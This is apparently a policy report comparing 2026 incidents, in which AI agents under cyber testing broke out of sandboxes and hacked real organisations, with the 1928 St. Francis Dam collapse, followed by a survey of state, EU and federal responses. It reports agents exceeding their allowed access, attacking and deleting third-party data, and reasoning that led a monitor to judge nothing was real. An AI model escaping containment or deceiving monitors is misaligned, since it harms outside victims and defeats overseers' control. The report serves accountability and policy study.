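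The main mistake was that the prompts in Anthropic's tests told the models they had no internet access when the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one scenario, Irregular had also invented a company whose name matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for the match and says Irregular normally checks for such overlaps.

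Irregular also explains why nobody noticed. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its logs are full of attacks because the simulations are exercises in attacking, and it says that real attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs included a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one. Anthropic has said that it generally reviewed only a sample.

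Security experts criticized Irregular's account. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it contained "a lot of marketing spin" (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). The account gave no dates and no total number of incidents, and it counted cases with a shared cause as a single incident. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But when it published in August, Google had known about its own case for weeks and had said nothing in public.

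Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping a model off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

These developers had already hired an outside specialist, so a rule that only required hiring one would not have prevented the break-ins. They lacked someone to check the specialist's sandbox. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests began would have helped, and that either company could have done it.

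Government specialists also made mistakes. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, but it hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But AISI noticed unusual traffic by July 28, stopped the runs within about an hour and published a detailed report a week later.

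### Security lapses or misbehaving models?

According to the Associated Press, industry critics blame many of the incidents on security lapses at the companies rather than on anything new about AI. The companies' own reports largely support this view. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI now says the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company also had warning signs in May and an outage in July, and restarted the tests without understanding either. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

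In July Anthropic largely agreed with the critics, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had accepted the models' written reasoning, in which they described everything around them as simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and changed its mind.

- Mythos 5 carried on with its attack even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.
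- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised this.
- An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, and Anthropic had presented this as an encouraging sign. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

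Two other facts count against a pure security explanation. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, whereas at Irregular the connection was open. The agents that Transluce traced were collecting ordinary data, not taking hacking tests, and they turned to hacking when they couldn't get the data from a website.

Neither explanation is enough alone. A sealed sandbox would very probably have prevented every break-in at Irregular, but it can't protect anyone from an agent that needs the internet for its work. Companies know how to close a connection, but when Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training, it found no single cause.

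### What developers changed

Developers announced most of their changes before September 29, when six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Several of the changes were pauses, most of which ended quickly. Reinforcement learning, which appears twice in the table, is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Change | Who and when | What happened next |
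| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped hacking tests | Anthropic, July 23 | Resumed by August 31 under new rules |
| Locked away the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, July | Still quarantined in late August |
| Cut off internet access for models under test | Irregular, by August 7 | To stay off until it has a new containment process |
| Paused riskier reinforcement learning | Anthropic, for several weeks | Mostly resumed by August 31 |
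| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI, for two weeks | Some work resuming by August 26, but its largest planned run still on hold |
| Paused training of its most advanced models | OpenAI, September 26 | End date not announced |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, September 28 | Released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

OpenAI's second pause came a day after it reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The company found no sign that the agents had compromised any of the sites. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "an extremely high bar". A developer loses money and time by holding back a finished model, so the delay is better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise to monitor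 more closely.

The new containment measures may last longer than the pauses. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitor on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic built software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

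Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The firms should check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it as it works. These rules are fairly similar to the State Engineer's requirements for what dam builders had to submit, except that Anthropic wrote them itself and can change or drop them.

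Anthropic had started some of its changes before it responded to the incidents. It began moving 150 product engineers to security work in April because its models were getting more capable, and most of the teams had met their goals by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as part of the response. Anthropic had also spent about a month that spring repairing training tasks that rewarded cheating.

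### How much outsiders can verify

Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released, but they know about the pauses in training, the monitoring and the searches of old records almost entirely from the developers. The only source for Irregular's decision to cut off internet access is one unnamed person who spoke to Semafor.

OpenAI let in three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, but it set the terms. They had a few days on site and could review only roughly the week around the break-in, so they couldn't judge controls that OpenAI added later. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows a broader review. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the break-ins and lets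 employees share confidential information.

Newer models seem to behave better, though the figures are Anthropic's own. In a simulation of a hacking test that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models. In November, Anthropic ran different tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the new Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

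That is a large drop, but Mythos 5.2 also produced text suggesting it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The model might be less careful when nothing suggests a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. But the company's live blocking software reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

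### Harm and delay compared with 1928

Unlike the St. Francis flood, the break-ins killed nobody, and companies have mostly reported harm to data. According to Anthropic's July account, in the worst of its first three cases, agents stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic added in September that the model had deleted records. In another case, 15 real systems ran malicious software that an agent had published. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that Meta's agent changed its victim's internal systems. Google's agent reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

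Most of the victims haven't been publicly identified. Anthropic and Meta didn't name the organisations that their agents broke into. Among those who spoke for known victims, Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell Australia. Neither is likely to move legislators as much as Megan Garcia did when she spoke about her son.

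People in the valleys below St. Francis knew within hours that the dam had failed. The public waited about four months to hear about the break-ins by Google's AI agents and about eight for the earliest by Anthropic's. These delays make the break-ins poor focusing events.

Many of the victims also hadn't noticed the break-ins, including both organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

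## What the law required of AI developers in 2026

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell anyone that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. MIT Technology Review reached that conclusion in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). By then, however, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union had started to enforce its own. None of these laws was a response to the break-ins. Illinois was the last to act, and its governor signed the bill on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

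### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, broad incident reporting and a kill switch for models. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature then passed SB 53, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called a "weaker sequel" in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

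The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or has started to. Most of the duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only inside the company
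- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under this law.

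A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable but gives it a reason to promise little. The law doesn't require independent review. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, and a developer that used none could perhaps comply by saying so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the third-party audits found in earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

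New York is stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of $3 million each. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by developers. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement with that office. The statement covers only addresses, owners and contact people, and unlike a safety permit, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe.

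Illinois kept an audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first in any state. Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same duty in the signed law. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

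Under the Senate's text, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require that they be read on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

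This audit requirement makes independent review a legal duty and specifies a kind of expert. But it is not a specialist requirement in the strict sense, because a developer that skips the audit can still train and release models. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered.

The audit also tests compliance with rules that the developer largely writes itself. Suppose a company's framework doesn't require staff to check a sandbox's internet connection before a test. If they leave the connection open, the auditor has no violation of the framework to report. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, so a good auditor might still raise the problem.

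Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. California, New York and Illinois show that legislators can act without a disaster. But audit requirements failed in California and New York before passing in Illinois, which gave companies until 2028 to comply. MIT Technology Review attributes the weaker laws to heavy industry lobbying.

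The laws may still reach most of the industry. Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators put the three states' share of the American AI market at about 40 percent, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws have in effect set a national standard.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay.

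A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries only if this helps manage the risk. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market or they can't find anyone qualified.

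The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales and order it to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of its people worked on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

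| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
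| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of yearly sales |
| Independent review | No | No | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |

The fines are very different in scale. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the EU's maximum would be $600 million.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

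The three states use the same definition. Any of these four events is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone reaches, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
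4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user.

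MIT Technology Review's version, as Newsroom America summarises it, mentions the 50 casualties, the $1 billion and the deception, but omits the rule on loss of control, under which a single injury is enough.

A dam failure can't qualify because a dam isn't an AI model, but we can ask what would happen if a model caused the same harm.

The St. Francis collapse killed more than 400 people, far more than the threshold, but a developer might not have to report a similar disaster involving its model. Suppose engineers asked a model to design a dam, the model reused the calculations from another site, and the dam broke. The case would involve no weapon and none of the listed crimes, and the model would have obeyed its users. The developer would have nothing to report unless a court interpreted "loss of control" broadly enough to cover bad engineering advice. If the model had instead seized the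 dam's controls and released the water, the same deaths would qualify under both the second and third rules.

Baldwin Hills killed five people and caused about $11 million in damage, which is around 1 percent of $1 billion, or perhaps 12 percent after inflation, so it doesn't meet the catastrophic risk test. The third rule would cover it if a model had caused those five deaths after escaping its developer's control, though anyone relying on the press summary would get this case wrong.

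The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by agents that had evaded OpenAI's control, so the conduct fits the definition well, but the harm was too small. Nobody was hurt, and the financial loss was far below $1 billion. Even the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI would be only a tenth of that.

The last possible ground for a duty to report is deception, which is more arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test meant to provoke hacking, but not an escape from OpenAI's own sandbox. They also took full control of one of the company's research clusters, which is a reasonable sign of higher catastrophic risk. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a deceptive technique. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in, though a prosecutor could make a respectable case that it did.

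OpenAI would have met California's deadline anyway, because it announced its role the day after it told Hugging Face. Google would have missed it, because it said nothing in public for about seven weeks after learning of its agents' break-ins. Under the EU's code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. That rule fits these cases much better, if the Act applies to testing at all.

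Legislators had considered covering near misses. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version of the New York act included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. That describes the agents at Hugging Face almost exactly. In California, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". By contrast, the federal order on automated cars requires companies to report a crash in which an air bag goes off, even if no one is hurt.

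The public might not hear about an incident reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

### What the states did after the break-ins

Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. They wrote that it "may have violated State and federal law", and mentioned consumer protection and data privacy. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena on August 20. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on September 30, which he said was part of an inquiry into "incidents", in the plural.

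These are demands for documents and don't accuse OpenAI of anything in court. Eight states did sue the company in October, over children's safety and misleading claims about its products.

Bonta is in the strongest position, because only California's frontier law was in force when the break-ins happened. The law requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's framework promised precautions that its staff didn't take, Bonta could seek a penalty, and he might not have to prove that one of the break-ins was a critical safety incident.

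Other states have to rely on consumer protection statutes, which legislators wrote to catch companies that cheat their customers. The owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over wasn't a customer, so a state would probably have to argue that OpenAI had misled its customers about how safely it runs its tests.

### Who is liable when nobody intended the break-in?

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer without authorisation. An executive order cites the Act in directing prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. But Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, found that former Justice Department officials disagree about whether the Act applies to the AI developers.

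Kiran Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to argue that any of the companies had meant to do this, and doubted that a court would treat an agent's intention as its developer's. Michael Zweiback said prosecutors had statutes they could use against a company that had tested its agents recklessly. Raj's doubt looks more serious, because the Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they entered it intentionally.

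The FBI seems unlikely to test the point. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models to commit crimes. As of September 24, the bureau had not announced any investigation of the developers.

A civil suit for negligence would be easier, since the victim wouldn't have to show that OpenAI intended anything. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told MIT Technology Review that a plaintiff could plausibly argue that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored it more closely. OpenAI's own account of the warning signs it missed supports that argument. But as of late September, Hugging Face had chosen not to sue, citing a lack of resources.

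Some people want developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their agents cause even if they had taken reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case that shows why this is contentious. An Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The developer, the user and the gym's software supplier could each plausibly bear some of the blame. Responsibility is much clearer in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI built the agents, set the task and ran the sandbox.

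### The Commission and the research exemption

On October 14 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent companies requests for information. She didn't name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

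The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) described on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

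The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Apollo Research quotes it as exempting "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market. The agents broke out during tests, and some lawyers think that is enough for the exemption to apply.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), and an agent inside someone else's servers is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. MLex says it is unclear, though, how the rule applies to an escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption also covers only models that aren't yet on the market, so it may apply to some break-ins and not others.

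The first argument seems reasonable, but it is awkward for the Commission. A company that plans a real-world test knows that the Act applies and can prepare. If an accident can turn an exempt test into a regulated one, the company finds out only after the accident that the Act applied. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to cover the testing phase directly.

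### How this compares with the 1917 exemption

In 1917 California trusted cities like Los Angeles to check their own dams. The frontier AI laws similarly let developers write their own binding safety frameworks. The EU's research exemption is a closer match. California couldn't review the St. Francis Dam because Los Angeles was building it, and the Commission may be unable to act on the break-ins because they happened before the models went on sale.

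The comparison fails in important respects. California exempted the biggest and most capable builders while regulating small irrigation districts, whereas the AI laws put most of their duties on the biggest companies and leave out the small ones. The EU's exemption also protects university laboratories and start-ups, so legislators have better reasons to keep some of it than California had to keep exempting Los Angeles. Finally, the 1917 exemption was so clear that everyone could see in 1928 that it had kept the state from regulating the dam, while the Commission may yet persuade a court that the EU's exemption doesn't cover these tests.

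The bigger difference is that Los Angeles needed the State Engineer's approval to build a dam once the legislature removed the 1917 exemption, while no AI developer needs such approval from an American state. If California widened its definition of a critical safety incident to include break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, officials would receive more reports, but they still couldn't stop a company from running the next test.

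## The pledge to hire external auditors and the bills in Congress

The main federal response to the break-ins was a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. It commits each company to hire an external auditor to check whether its safety controls work. Members of Congress have proposed laws that go much further, but none had passed by early December.

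### The accord

The accord's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The list doesn't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the main commitments. Each company will have "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A board committee will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends (its alignment). Duball adds that the staff who oversee models should have enough authority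 to keep the models from hacking into other systems.

The accord also leaves room for legislation, saying that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and that more could follow.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, called the commitments voluntary. Trump expected the companies to end up "policing each other", but the break-ins offer little support for that. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, but the only ones who caught another company's agents were independent researchers and Hugging Face, which was a victim.

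Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given METR access before they signed the accord, so it may require little new from either company.

### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates. On December 3 the companies met administration officials and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

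- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

None of the six appears to have named its auditor by December 6.

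The companies face no penalty for missing a date. They have agreed on when to hire an auditor, but, as Stan notes, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and keep its promise even if the first audit took two years.

It is also unclear what the auditor will examine. The accord describes someone who assesses whether a company's controls work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes someone hired "to monitor model safety", which is a bigger and vaguer job. The controls are meant to cover "critical areas" and stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", but the companies can decide which areas are critical and what counts as unexpected.

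The order of the dates is also a little odd, because the board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day the minimum standards come into force, when the auditor may have been at work for only a month. At its first meeting, the committee can check that the company has hired people and written documents, but it will have very little evidence of whether the controls work.

The pledge to hire external auditors is not a specialist requirement in the sense used for geologists, because a company that still has no auditor on January 1 can keep training and releasing models.

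### The White House task force

Trump assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and had 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord.

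Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's three vice chairs, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar problems. This could fill a gap, since state laws mostly don't require developers to report a break-in that hurts nobody. The task force has also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its topics. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

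The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. But the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

The warning is credible because a government order had already led to two models being taken off the market that year. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

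This happened quickly, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in. But the order took the models away from Americans only because Anthropic's sign-up system couldn't verify nationality. A company that could do so would have kept most of its American customers. California's State Engineer also had wide discretion over dams, but the legislature had specified which dams he could stop and required builders to come to him first.

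### How the bills developed

Members of Congress proposed compulsory audits before the break-ins. On June 4, 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists mandatory third-party audits of frontier developers among the draft's provisions. California's dam law had a similar history, since the Reclamation Board had recommended state supervision twelve years before St. Francis failed.

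The June draft would also have preempted, or overridden, some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It kept independent audits and would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported of the standards.

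The break-ins then began to shape the proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act also appeared on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add language on containing models to that bill. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

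Around the start of December, members of Congress put forward three stronger proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would examine models so the government doesn't have to test them itself.

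| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests models | — | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who may block a model | Department of Homeland Security, in emergencies | The government, if a model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary | The government, which must approve a model before release |
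| Stronger state laws | — | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | — |
| Sponsors | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Trahan (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |

Roll Call and Hashim and colleagues leave out the details marked with a dash.

The treatment of state law has changed the most. In June, even a bipartisan draft that required audits would have suspended state rules. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state rules. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The change may have reduced Republican support. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act but hasn't formally joined the new one,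 although Trahan says they are still talking.

### What the bills would do

The MONITOR Act comes closest to California's 1929 dam law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does case by case. If approval depends on an independent organisation's evaluation, the act would also create a specialist requirement in the strict sense.

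Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

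The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators might face the same difficulty as the auditors in Illinois, who will mainly check whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself.

The narrower Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that couldn't shut down its model could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day. A week of defiance could cost $140 million, far more than the $1 million that California can seek for a violation. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the act covers.

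A kill switch probably wouldn't have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the department can't order a shutdown if nobody has noticed the problem. OpenAI could presumably have shut its agents down at any time, but it didn't know what they were doing until nine days after they started on Hugging Face's servers.

A release licence would also have come too late, since the agents escaped during tests before release. The SAFE AI Act is better here because government evaluators would test models both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them. But a developer might argue that running a hacking test doesn't count as using a model, much as companies may argue in Europe that the AI Act exempts research. Requiring a sandbox check before any risky test would be more direct, and Congress could add that requirement to any of these bills.

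The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028. The engineers and inspectors of 1929 could work with that kind of delay because a large dam took years to build and then changed little for decades. Anthropic, by contrast, went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months.

### Anthropic's own bill

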